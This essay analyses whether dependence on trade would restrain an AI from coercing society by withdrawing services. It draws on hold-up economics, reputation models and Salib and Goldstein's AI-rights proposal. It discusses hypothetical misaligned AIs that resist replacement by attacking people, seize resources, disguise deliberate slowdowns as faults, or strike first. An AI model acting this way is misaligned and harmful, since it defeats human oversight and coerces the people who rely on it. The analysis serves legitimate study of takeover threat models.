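# Whether dependence on a functioning economy would restrain an AI from withdrawing services

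## How the need for paying customers restrains an operator

An electricity company, a telephone network or a payment system could do great harm to the people it serves by stopping. Such firms seldom try to profit from that power, partly because a firm that cuts off its customers loses its income and gives every buyer a reason to look for another supplier. Banks, hospitals and public offices are now handing more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether AI systems could coerce society by threatening to stop if it came to rely on them.

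People who worry that an AI might withdraw services start from human reliance on it. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, lists violence and threats of economic coercion among the methods of "hard power" that an AI might use against humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, count AI systems that slip from meaningful human control among the threats to national security, along with rival states and terrorists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how reliance could weaken that control. An organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down and still leave it running because it has no replacement. Shutting the system down is easier if the organisation has fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and procedures it has tested in advance.

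Reliance of this kind determines how much a stoppage would hurt, but not whether anyone would gain by threatening one. Sceptics point out that people already rely on utilities and online platforms, which rarely rule anyone. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a similar comparison, classing AI with electricity and the internet as a technology that can transform an economy without being anything like a separate species. Inferring that AI won't be used for coercion is a further step, which depends on why utilities don't coerce their customers. If the reason is that they need those customers, the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that an AI system would need customers too.

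### Operators, withdrawal and dependence

An *operator* is the firm, state body or AI system that decides whether a service keeps running. The operator of a commercial AI service is normally the company that sells access to it. The dispute concerns cases in which the AI system has become the operator, formally or in practice.

*Service withdrawal* means stopping or sharply cutting a service that others rely on, or threatening to, in order to gain something. The purpose is part of the definition, so a blackout after a storm does not count, and neither does a firm's decision to close an unprofitable line of business.

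A water company that disconnects a household for not paying loses one bad account, and its other customers go on paying. Cutting off a whole society is a far more powerful threat, but it puts all of the operator's revenue there at risk at once and brings the government into the dispute.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on the ethics of AI systems, defines a threat as coercive when one party threatens to make another worse off unless the other chooses from a restricted set of options, and the first party has no independent right to impose that restriction. By this test, disconnecting a household for an unpaid bill is normally legitimate. The paper also describes a case on a scale between a single household and a whole society. As job openings move online, a firm that controls access to them can demand more and more personal data from users. Each user faces the threat of a lockout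 alone, so the firm never has to stop the whole service and puts hardly any revenue at risk. The need for paying customers therefore does little to prevent this kind of coercion, and the restraint sceptics describe applies mainly to large, open threats.

In *mutual dependence*, each side would lose something it needs if dealings stopped. The dependence is *asymmetric* if one side would lose much less than the other. Economists who study bargaining describe this using the *disagreement point*, what each side is left with if bargaining fails. A side with a good disagreement point can hold out for better terms.

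### What an operator needs from the people it serves

An operator may depend on revenue, inputs, its reputation, and the legal protection of its property. The inputs include fuel, replacement equipment, and the labour of engineers and repair crews, and the operator usually buys most of these in the same economy where it sells its service. Its reputation matters because lenders, suppliers and future customers watch how it treats its current customers. It needs legal protection because it owns its cables and bank balance only as long as courts and police treat them as its own.

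These four can fail at very different speeds. If a power company blacked out a country for ransom, the authorities would probably freeze its accounts and send police into its control rooms well before the lost sales began to hurt it.

For a firm's owners, profit is close to a *final goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. Labour and fuel are *instrumental needs*, things an agent must have to get what it wants. A *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might not value money for its own sake but still need a lot of it to pay for electricity and chips. Such a system would have a reason to keep its customers, but unlike a shareholder, it would want their money only as a means to its other goals.

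A system that could make its own electricity and chips would be in another position altogether, whatever its goals were. The relevant quantity there is its *independence from humans*: the share of its output that it could keep producing without human work, institutions or infrastructure. Arguments about AI and service withdrawal often run these two cases together. An AI with a non-monetary goal may be as dependent as any utility, while an AI built purely to make money could, with enough robots and power stations, stop needing human workers. (If its goal were money that people will accept, it would of course still need people to accept it.)

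### When the loss of future business outweighs the gain

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard economic account of this restraint. It examines when a firm will keep promises that no court can enforce. In its model, customers cannot check a product's quality before they buy it, so a firm can promise high quality, deliver the minimum and keep the savings. The firm can do this only once, because all customers hear about it and never again buy from that firm any product they cannot check in advance.

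One might expect the threat of losing every customer to be enough. Klein and Leffler showed that it is not. Suppose that competition has pushed the price down until it just covers the cost of honest production. Then an honest firm earns nothing above cost, so it gives up nothing when its customers leave, and cheating always pays. The threat works only if the firm has *future rents* to lose, meaning the profit above cost that it expects from continuing to serve. Their condition is that the present value of those rents must be greater than the one-off gain from cheating. If rents of R a year would continue forever, and the operator discounts future money at a rate r, then a gain of G fails to tempt it as long as

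R / r > G

This is the logic of *repeated dealing*: trade that both sides expect to continue, so that cheating today costs business tomorrow.

Klein and Leffler pointed out that the rents can come from capital a firm cannot resell, as well as from a high price, because that capital loses its value when the customers leave. They compare such investments to collateral. This matters for utilities, whose regulators often hold prices close to cost. A water company may earn only a normal return and still have a lot to lose, since pipes under a city are worth very little anywhere else. Computer hardware is easier to redeploy than pipes. An AI operator that lost its customers could put at least some of its machines to other work, so the same amount of investment would restrain it less.

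Klein and Leffler were writing mostly about shoddy goods, but they said that the value of future exchanges can support promises of every type, which includes a promise to keep a service running. Their model assumes that news of cheating reaches everyone, which is nearly true for a public ultimatum but less so for a badly made appliance. It also assumes that managers care only about wealth and that customers freely choose whom to deal with, but customers of critical infrastructure tend to lack that choice.

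News spreads less readily when an operator does its work badly than when it stops working. MacLeod (2006), in *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, distinguishes "normal" goods, which work nearly every time, from "innovative" goods such as research, which usually fails. He finds that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism varies greatly with what is sold. Electricity is a normal good in his sense, and a blackout is obvious. If an AI system does research for its customers, a deliberate slowdown could look like ordinary bad luck, so customers might not notice it and would then have no reason to leave.

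### A worked example

If an operator earns rents of $50 million a year, discounts future money at 10% and expects to serve forever, its future rents are worth 50 / 0.10 = $500 million. If it could extract $300 million once by threatening to cut everyone off, but all its customers would then leave for good, the threat would leave it $200 million worse off. The table shows how that result changes as the assumptions change.

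| Assumption | Present value of rents lost (millions) | Does a threat worth 300 million pay? |
|---|---|---|
| All customers can leave, operator stays forever | 500 | No |
| Operator expects to leave in five years | about 190 | Yes |
| Only a fifth of customers can ever leave | 100 | Yes |
| All customers can leave, but only after six years | about 282 | Yes |
| Operator expects to leave in 15 years | about 380 | No |
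| Three quarters of customers can leave | 375 | No |
| Three quarters can leave, and operator leaves in 15 years | about 285 | Yes |

The five-year figure is the present value of 50 million a year for five years. The break-even points are not extreme. The threat becomes profitable if the operator expects to be gone within about nine and a half years, or if fewer than 60% of customers could go elsewhere. The last three rows show that two modest changes can together remove the restraint, even though neither does so alone.

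The more customers rely on an operator, the weaker this restraint becomes. Captive customers, who have no alternative, will pay more to avoid a cutoff, so the operator gains more from a threat. It also loses less by making one, because they will still be customers afterwards. The sceptics' comparison with utilities is therefore least reassuring for the services people need most. Time restores some of the restraint, because captive customers can build alternatives. In the example, a threat still fails even if that takes them five years.

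The row for an operator that leaves in five years illustrates the *last-period problem*, in which the restraint weakens when one side expects the dealings to end. Klein and Leffler describe a more extreme version in a footnote. Suppose that both the firm and its customers know the date of the final sale. The firm will cheat on that sale because nothing comes after it. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay extra for quality in the final period. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, so it will cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no high-quality sale ever takes place. This result depends on customers knowing the final date in advance. If they know only that firms do not last forever, a price above cost can still keep most firms honest, although customers will sometimes be cheated by a firm in its final period.

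An AI system may face a last period because its developer plans to retrain it or replace it with a newer model, or because the system expects to become able to manage without customers. In either case, the total length of the relationship matters less than when each side believes it will end.

### When the prize is not money

Firms sometimes want things other than cash, such as a change in the law. That adds a term to the inequality. Let L stand for the present value of the rents lost, G for the money gained and V for the value of the non-monetary prize. The threat fails to pay as long as

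L > G + V

If the operator in the example could extract 300 million and also the repeal of a regulation, worth 250 million to its owners, it would gain 550 million and lose 500 million. The threat would then become profitable, even with nothing else about the business changed.

For a firm, this is only bookkeeping, since owners can put a price on a repealed regulation. An AI with a non-monetary final goal would do the conversion in the other direction: dollars would count only for what they contribute to the goal. Call that contribution w per dollar. If the AI demands only the non-monetary prize, and V now measures how far the prize advances its goal, the condition becomes

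w × L > V

Several terms could then differ from those of a firm. The contribution w depends on whether money buys anything that the AI cannot get another way. If the system could keep up 90% of its output without human help, an independence of 90%, losing 500 million in rents would matter to it roughly as much as losing 50 million matters to a firm. An independence of only 40% would reduce the effective loss to the 300 million at stake in the example. But independence is measured by output, and one missing part can stop all production. A system that made nine tenths of its own components but could not make the rest might have an independence close to zero.

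V could be very large if the goal is open-ended and the prize is something like freedom from human oversight. But the discount rate might well favor restraint, because an AI that gave distant years nearly as much weight as the present would value a long stream of future revenue more than an impatient shareholder does, provided it expected to be around to collect it.

The remaining term in the inequality is the penalties people could impose on the operator in return. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a bargaining model in which human leverage over an AI has two sources: the AI's dependence on what people supply, and the penalties they can impose on it if bargaining fails. He measures those penalties relative to everything the AI could produce with all resources and at full productivity. A penalty of fixed size, which might ruin a small operator,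 therefore matters less as the AI becomes more productive. Penalties belong on the left-hand side of the inequality with lost revenue, so someone who expects little restraint from lost revenue could still argue that penalties would restrain the operator. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that both sources of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

### Hold-up

Economists call the small-scale version of service withdrawal a *hold-up*. One party waits until the other has made an investment tied to their relationship, and then demands better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with the example of a printing press.

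The owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay 5,500 dollars a day. Running it costs 1,500 a day and its fixed costs are 4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim to be short of money and push the rent down towards 3,500, because the only other publisher in the area would pay at most that much and moving the machine elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of just 1,000 a day. The owner could lose up to 2,000 a day and still prefer that to the alternatives.

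A supplier can also threaten its customer, which is the case that matters here. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses a lot of money, so a press owner can demand more than 5,500 if the publisher has no other press within reach. Klein and colleagues add that a threat to pull out the press is credible even though it is illegal and a judge might forbid it, because even a very short stoppage imposes substantial costs. The owner may not need to make an open threat, since he can allege breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs that the publisher will have trouble disproving in court. An operator that disguises a withdrawal as a fault also avoids much of the damage to its reputation, which somewhat weakens the point that ultimatums are public.

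Customers who expect a hold-up keep standby facilities, hold larger stocks and avoid investments that would lock them in, or they buy the supplier outright. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait and can use presses all over the country, generally do not. A modern society can rarely wait or switch suppliers that easily when it needs electricity or payments.

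In *Why Hold-Ups Occur* (1996), Benjamin Klein returned to the question of why hold-ups happen if they are so foreseeable. He argues that the written contract and the threat of lost business together create a "self-enforcing range" of market conditions within which both parties do better by keeping to the deal. Nobody can write a contract for every contingency, so the parties accept some risk that conditions will move outside this range. When that happens, one party gains more from a hold-up than it would lose if the other ended the relationship, so a partner who has behaved well for years may stop doing so. The contract itself can make the hold-up possible, since a party can insist on a fixed price that is now far from the market price.

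In the worked example, the need for paying customers restrains the operator from making any threat worth less than 500 million. A threat worth 300 million is within that limit. If a hard winter or a war made uninterrupted power so valuable that the same threat became worth 900 million, this need would no longer be enough to restrain the operator, even with the same owners and customers. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it may mean only that conditions have kept the value of a threat below the limit. This makes it hard to extrapolate from utilities to AI. The limit depends on how much people rely on the service, how easily they could replace it and how much the operator needs them. These conditions have changed fairly slowly for water and electricity, and there is little reason to expect the same for AI.

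### Who needs whom more

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that states gain power over their trading partners through unequal dependence. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Both sides gained from that trade, but a state could arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners much more than itself, and then win concessions by threatening to interrupt it. Hirschman called this the influence effect. Sceptics sometimes argue that AI would need people as much as people need AI, so neither side could threaten the other. On Hirschman's account, it is not enough to show that both sides would lose from a break, because one could still lose much less than the other.

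Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, tested the idea on two decades of trade data. They measured one country's power over another by the share of the other's imports it supplies, either overall or in the sector where that share is highest, and compared this with a database of 19 million diplomatic and political events. Two countries met and negotiated more when the imbalance of power between them grew. Power over the partner's imports had a much stronger effect than power over its exports. Liu and Yang argue that this is because a buyer who loses a supply immediately loses a lot, while a seller who loses some sales loses little, since those sales earned little above their cost.

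That asymmetry is evidence against the idea that losing customers restrains a supplier, but it depends on Liu and Yang's assumption that producers earn zero profit. Klein and Leffler found that lost sales deter nobody in that case. A supplier with large rents would have more to lose. Liu and Yang's outcome measure is also rather indirect. More meetings suggest that governments take the leverage seriously, but they don't show who gave way. Their data do undermine the assumption that larger economies have more leverage. Taiwan has power over many larger economies because it dominates a few sectors such as semiconductors, and a small AI operator in the right position might have similar leverage over a country's economy.

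The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued, in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), that Hirschman's conclusion does not follow even when dependence is very unequal. Suppose a service costs 60 to provide and is worth 100 to its customers, which leaves a gain of 40 to divide. The operator needs the deal less than the customers do, so it bargains for 30 of the 40. Now it also wants a political concession that would cost the customers 10. They are already paying the highest price the operator could bargain for, so they will grant the concession only if the price drops by at least 10. The operator will agree to that only if the concession is worth more than 10 to it, and this is true however the 40 is split. Unequal dependence gives the stronger side a better price, but it has to give up some of that price if it also wants political influence.

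This is a strong argument against concluding that AI can dictate to society simply because society depends on it, but the argument rests on conditions that utilities and AI may not meet. It assumes that the operator is already using all its bargaining power. A utility whose regulator holds its price far below what customers would pay has unused power, which it could in principle use to get something other than a higher price. Wagner's model also has only two parties, with complete information about each other, and he allowed that in a supply interruption, as with oil, a seller's bargaining power might exceed its market power. His condition for political influence is that the stronger side must gain more from the concession than the weaker side loses by making it. That looks much easier to satisfy when the stronger side does not care about money for its own sake. An AI that badly wanted a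 particular concession would readily accept a low price for its services to get it, and people might even see this as a good deal at the time.

Using dependence as leverage also tends to weaken it. In *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, a recent restatement of Hirschman, the economist Eichengreen notes that targeted states build up stocks, shift their trade to reliable partners and retaliate where they can. Some 1,700 banks, for instance, now take part directly or indirectly in China's alternative to the dollar payment system. Hirschman himself wrote three decades later that he had paid too little attention to the forces that counteract dependence (Hirschman, in *Beyond asymmetry*). In the terms of the worked example, every threat raises the share of customers who will be able to leave before the next one. An operator that wants to keep its leverage therefore has a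 reason to use it sparingly, though one that expects to use it only once may have a reason to ask for a lot.

### Regulation and law

The need for paying customers only partly explains why utilities behave well. Klein and Leffler assumed that courts do not enforce contracts so that they could study the loss of future business on its own. Real utilities typically work under a licence, with a duty to serve and a regulator who controls their prices. A government facing a deliberate blackout could also take over the network. Klein and colleagues cite the economist Victor Goldberg, who treated some government regulation as protecting a "right to be served", which guarantees customers who have arranged their lives around one supplier that it will not exploit their dependence.

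The law is also a limited restraint. MacLeod notes that a wronged buyer will sue only if the damages exceed the cost of the suit, and the press owner's illegal threat works because the harm occurs before a court can act. Still, penalties can be large enough to change the result. The operator in the example with four fifths of its customers captive stands to lose 100 million in rents, but its threat is worth 300 million, so the economic restraint fails. Suppose its network is worth 800 million and there is an even chance that the state would seize it in response to the threat. The expected loss rises by 400 million to 500 million, which makes the threat unprofitable. The law then provides four fifths of the restraint on this operator, but someone who knows only that it has never threatened its customers could easily attribute its behavior to its need for their money.

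## The view that an AI would lose by ending its trade with people

The law and the need for customers together restrain most utilities. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that both could also restrain a misaligned AI. They accept that such an AI would have goals its makers do not share and might be able to do enormous harm. But they think it could still achieve more of its goals by trading with people than by fighting them, as long as the law lets it keep what it earns.

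Their argument concerns AI systems they call moderate-power, which have very roughly human-level abilities and might win or lose a fight with people. People can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could overpower humanity with hardly any losses.

### Why each side would attack by default

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and courts and police would back the company. Replacement would stop the old system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. But a limited act of resistance would turn many more people against it, which gives it a reason to disable them permanently before they can disable it. New legal penalties would hardly deter the system, because they would be little worse than the replacement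 it already expects.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with numbers. Each side can either attack, meaning it tries to permanently disempower or destroy the other, or leave it alone.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking, whatever people do. If people attack, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The result depends on the ranking of the payoffs, not their exact size. The ranking assumes that war destroys resources and that it is better to strike than to be struck. Salib and Goldstein allow that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose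 this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How small contracts could change the game

The two sides can't solve the problem by agreeing not to fight, because if one of them broke the agreement and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. An AI that obeyed its owner would have to get more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight, and people would have to keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The arrangement therefore needs more than 4,000 to share out, so it can work if a successful attack on a passive opponent yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999. People would also be tempted to take the right away later, since everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

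Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. For instance, people might give an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. Without a court, this exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain, 5 if it cheats an honest partner, 0 if its partner cheats it and 1 if both cheat. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating an honest partner yields only 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain. A court can enforce a bargain of this size because the court's own survival isn't at stake.

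Each side could gain 5,000 from an attack, which can happen only once, but it gains 3 from every exchange, and exchanges can be repeated. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Trade creates this value because each side gives up something it values less than what it receives.

Peace still isn't guaranteed, because an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too, getting 1,000 instead of nothing. The contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is best for both sides, but only if each trusts the other to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as evidence that people intend to trade.

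The figure of 1,667 rounds depends on two simplifications. The first is that an attack always pays 5,000, which replaces whatever the attacker has already earned from trade. A real attacker would presumably keep its past earnings, and might also seize the wealth that people had built up in the meantime. A long history of trade would then do nothing to deter an attack, and at every point the AI would need to expect another 1,667 rounds of trade to prefer continuing.

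The second simplification is that the model has no discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds required, but this is true only at low rates. By Klein and Leffler's test, a stream of 3 per round is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount rate is below 0.06% a round. That is about 3% a year with one exchange a week, and more than 20% with one a day. Above the limit, no number of rounds is enough. The argument could still hold, since an AI could make many exchanges a day and might care about the distant future almost as much as the present. But the volume of trade matters a lot, and Salib and Goldstein assume that there will be enough. In episode 44 of Daniel Filan's podcast, Salib said that the model was very simple and that he would like game theorists to develop it.

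The model also leaves out actions between breaking a contract and total war, such as withdrawing services. Suppose that an AI shut down a payment network for a week to win a concession. If people had no alternative and had to return to it, the AI would lose a week of trade rather than all future trade. They could sue, but a threat can succeed before a court acts, as it did for the owner of the printing press. They might also revoke the AI's rights, and the fear of that could deter it. Still, the model gives an AI a much clearer reason to avoid war than to avoid a short stoppage.

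### Why an AI that does not want money might hire people

This argument holds even if the AI does not value money. The payoffs measure how far each side achieves its goals, whatever those are. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose final goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI would never run out of uses for computing time.

Suppose this AI is better than people at every task, including maintaining its own computers. It could steer robots around the server racks, but that would take computing time away from the search for primes. It may do better to hire people for the maintenance and give them in return something it can produce with little computing time, such as the formula for a vaccine. Trade is then an instrumental need, because it frees computing time for the AI's only goal.

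The principle behind this is *comparative advantage*. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than another person would, even if they are worse at it. Salib explained it to Filan with the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, a tax preparer, would need an hour and charges $300. Alice would lose $1,000 in fees by doing the return herself, so she saves $700 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

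In the article, Alice bills only $1,000 an hour, so she would give up $500 by doing the work herself and saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty is equally good at her job in both versions, but hiring her saves more in the first because Alice's time is worth more. Salib and Goldstein infer that an AI could gain more from human help as it becomes more capable, as long as people can do something for it and it has a better use for its own time.

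Alice's time is scarce because there is only one of her, whereas an AI can copy itself. Its scarce input is more likely to be chips or electricity, and Salib and Goldstein think its reason to trade depends heavily on which. People don't need specialised AI chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could save some by giving work to people. An AI that was short of energy would compete with people for it. If it could do every job with less energy than a person, it would have a reason to take the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might escape this shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips could become the constraint again. Even so, the AI might find it easier to take the existing power stations first.

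### Why reputation may need the law behind it

Filan asked Salib why contract rights were necessary. Most purchases are too small to sue over, so sellers usually stay honest to protect their reputations, and an AI might do the same.

Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal in the economy, but he thought that much of its effect depended on the law. At present, anyone who promises to pay an AI can refuse without penalty, and the AI's developer can take whatever it has earned. He asked Filan to imagine Apple in this position. It could not enforce a large contract, and it would have no recourse if the people who held its passwords emptied its accounts or if someone threatened to burn down its headquarters unless it handed over 10,000 phones. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that informal enforcement works in some places, but these tend to be small, close-knit communities where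 the same people deal with one another repeatedly. Someone who pays a stranger $6,000 for a home battery wants to be able to sue if it never arrives.

Klein and Leffler's theory supports Salib here, because an AI that can't own anything has no future rents to lose, however much its developer earns from it. Its reputation might still matter to it in other ways, for example if a trusted system is less likely to be shut down. But that is a weaker and quite different restraint from the one that keeps a power company honest. Salib's answer also makes the view more conditional than it first appears, because the restraint now depends on a legal system that both sides expect to last. (Whether an AI would need property law for its own purposes is a separate argument.)

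### The comparison with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this comparison misidentifies the reason, which is that people can't tell ants what work they want done or that they would pay for it. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to cracks that nobody can reach, and people can't get most of it by force.

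She estimates what such a deal would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so $5 might be enough to draw them away from foraging. One kind of ant can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, so a colony could probably keep up with the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which she puts at about 50 grams. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States. The ants would be cheaper, even though cleaning is a job where they have one of their smallest advantages.

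An AI could talk to people, so it wouldn't face the communication barrier that prevents people from trading with ants. Grace thinks even very simple messages would allow some trade. If people could tell the ants in a house that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both sides would gain.

But one of her examples weakens the argument, because communication would let an AI threaten people as well as trade with them. She counts "go over there and we won't kill you" as a productive deal with ants. The deal is better for the ants than extermination, but an AI that made people the same offer would be coercing them.

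Filan suggested that a very advanced AI might find human help more trouble than it was worth, even for sweeping around its servers, because it would have to explain which parts nobody may touch and which broom to use on the rest. Salib accepted that the effort of explaining could prevent a trade that would otherwise benefit both sides. Ants can do things that people can't, but Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything that people do at some point, which would make people less useful to an AI than ants could be to us. She expects that this may take a while and that people could keep various niche uses until then. Her argument rebuts one reason for thinking that trade is impossible, but it doesn't show how much an AI would gain from trade.

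### Trade compared with seizure and replacement

Comparative advantage shows that trading with someone can be better than ignoring them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an online post, gives a numerical example. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20, and the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. But an AI that could take what people have, or use their resources to build something more productive, would have options besides trading with people or ignoring them.

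Both sides gain from trade, but trade saves the AI only 10 joules. Seizing the person's 10,000 joules would give it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos. If a failed attempt would lose the AI only its trade with the person, seizure would be worth trying at any chance of success above one in a thousand. The gains from trade here are therefore far too small to restrain the AI. In Hirschman's terms, this is an extreme case of asymmetric dependence.

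Yudkowsky makes the same point with a historical example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Comparative advantage did not imply that Europeans would gain most by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than its inhabitants' labour.

The standard account of comparative advantage takes the number of each kind of worker as given, but an AI could replace people by turning the resources that support them into more AI. Suppose the $300 Alice pays Betty could instead run a second copy of Alice for an hour. The copy could finish two tax returns or earn $2,000, so Alice would have no reason to hire Betty.

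Comparative advantage also does not set a minimum wage. Alice would pay up to $1,000 to avoid doing her own return, but if thousands of Bettys competed for the job, the price could fall below what any of them needed to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore argues that people could always have something useful to do and still not flourish, and cites the fall in the number of horses. Salib similarly conceded to Filan that a large surplus of human labour could push wages almost to zero.

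*AGI will not make labor worthless* sets out a framework in which people would fare better than horses did. Engines were a perfect substitute for horses, but AI isn't a perfect substitute for people, who can also use new machines to become more productive. People will also own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that other people make. This last reason doesn't apply to an AI operating in its own right, because it would decide for itself what to buy.

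Salib and Goldstein recognise that the loss of trade may not be enough to restrain an AI, so they also consider what it would lose in a conflict. Seizing resources by force would benefit the AI only if it could win with hardly any risk of defeat, using cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact, and act too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite. They suggest that people could deliberately increase the AI's losses, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. An AI might lose a lot from this, while people could get by with ordinary computers.

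This is a reasonable answer to the hamburger example. If attacking risks its own destruction, the AI will no longer do it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. But the restraint then comes largely from the threat of retaliation and much less from the benefits of trade. If the AI found a way to protect itself from retaliation, the restraint could fail even while trade was flourishing.

The same authors set a limit to their argument. If an AI could attack and lose almost nothing, and had no use for human labour, it would have no reason to cooperate, and granting it rights would make no difference. They say that people would be dead either way. They place this limit very high, because until an AI escaped almost all constraints, it would have better things to do with its time than the work people could do for it. That high limit applies to whether an AI would gain anything from trade. An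 AI could have reason to seize resources before reaching it, since it could still gain something from human work but gain more from taking the resources that support that work.

### What happens if both sides can see the end of trade

The last-period problem is especially serious here because an AI's abilities may keep growing. Suppose both sides know that human labour will be useless to the AI after a certain date. Each expects an attack then, and striking first is an advantage, so each has a reason to attack sooner. As with Klein and Leffler's final sale, the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present, and war breaks out while trade is still valuable to both sides.

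Filan put a version of this to Salib. AI systems are easier to improve than human brains, so both sides might expect AIs to become strong enough to take everything. People would then want to strike first, and the AIs would want to preempt them. Salib accepted the logic, saying that if everyone could predict the date of a war, they would have a reason to start it now. He thought Filan should be "medium worried" about this.

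Salib's main reply was that the end of trade would affect decisions now only if it were both predictable and close, not two million years away. People, firms and countries mostly behave as if their dealings could continue indefinitely, even when one side is much stronger. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but conquest has costs, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. He added that comparative advantage makes it hard to say when an AI would stop gaining from trade. In the meantime, the law could help shape the long run, for example by making an AI accept limits on the pace of AI progress as a condition of keeping its rights.

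Klein and Leffler's result gives this reply some support, since a relationship can survive if nobody knows which exchange will be the last. But the chance that trade ends after any given round must also be low. If each round brings a gain of 3 and an attack is worth 5,000 on top of past earnings, that chance must be below about one in 1,667. At one exchange a day, both sides must expect trade to last more than four and a half years on average. Each advance in AI could shorten that estimate, and the restraint would fail once it fell below the limit, even if nobody yet knew when trade would end. If both sides could foresee that moment, the unravelling would start again from there.

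Salib told Filan that both sides must believe the game could go on indefinitely. Filan asked whether people should then avoid finding out if it could. Salib acknowledged the concern, but on balance he thought it better to know more, because people who know what is coming have a chance to change it.

An appendix to the article by Salib and Goldstein describes a game of exactly three rounds in which both sides cooperate to the end. The game avoids unravelling only because an attacker forfeits its past earnings. Each round of cooperation adds 4 to a player's total, and an attack on a player who doesn't attack yields 10. By the last round each player has earned 8. Cooperating once more brings the total to 12, while attacking replaces the 8 with 10, so neither attacks. If an attacker kept the 8, it would finish with 18. It would then attack in the last round, and the other player would have a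 reason to attack sooner.

Salib and Goldstein also discuss how trade itself might hasten the point at which an AI no longer needs to cooperate with people, because the AI could spend its earnings on research or weapons. They propose legal duties to prevent this, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight. A violation might do no immediate harm, so the fine would depend on how much it helped the AI towards becoming uncontrollable. Such duties could make trade restrain an AI for longer, but only if people can detect violations and the AI still has enough to lose from a fine.

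### How war could break out despite the gains from peace

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the *bargaining model of war*, a standard tool in political science, to examine why two sides might fight even though both would prefer a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% from fighting, which is its disagreement point. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war, so a peaceful bargain is always available if they agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep to it. He argues that both conditions are unusually likely to fail between people and AIs.

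The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believed it had a 70% chance, each would expect 56% of the total from a war, and no division could give both that much. Such a disagreement is plausible because test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and people and AIs have never fought a war. Each side would also have a reason to bluff, and people may be overconfident because they find it hard to imagine AIs as independent agents.

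If peaceful trade made the total 15% larger, there would be enough to give each side its 56%, and a bargain would again be possible. The gains from trade can therefore offset a moderate misjudgement, but not a large one.

Disputes over a service could go wrong in a similar way. Goldstein imagines AI systems starting to cooperate on a small scale, such as by striking at companies that employ them. If a company and its AI workers disagreed about how long it could manage without them, both might refuse to give way, leading to a stoppage that left both worse off.

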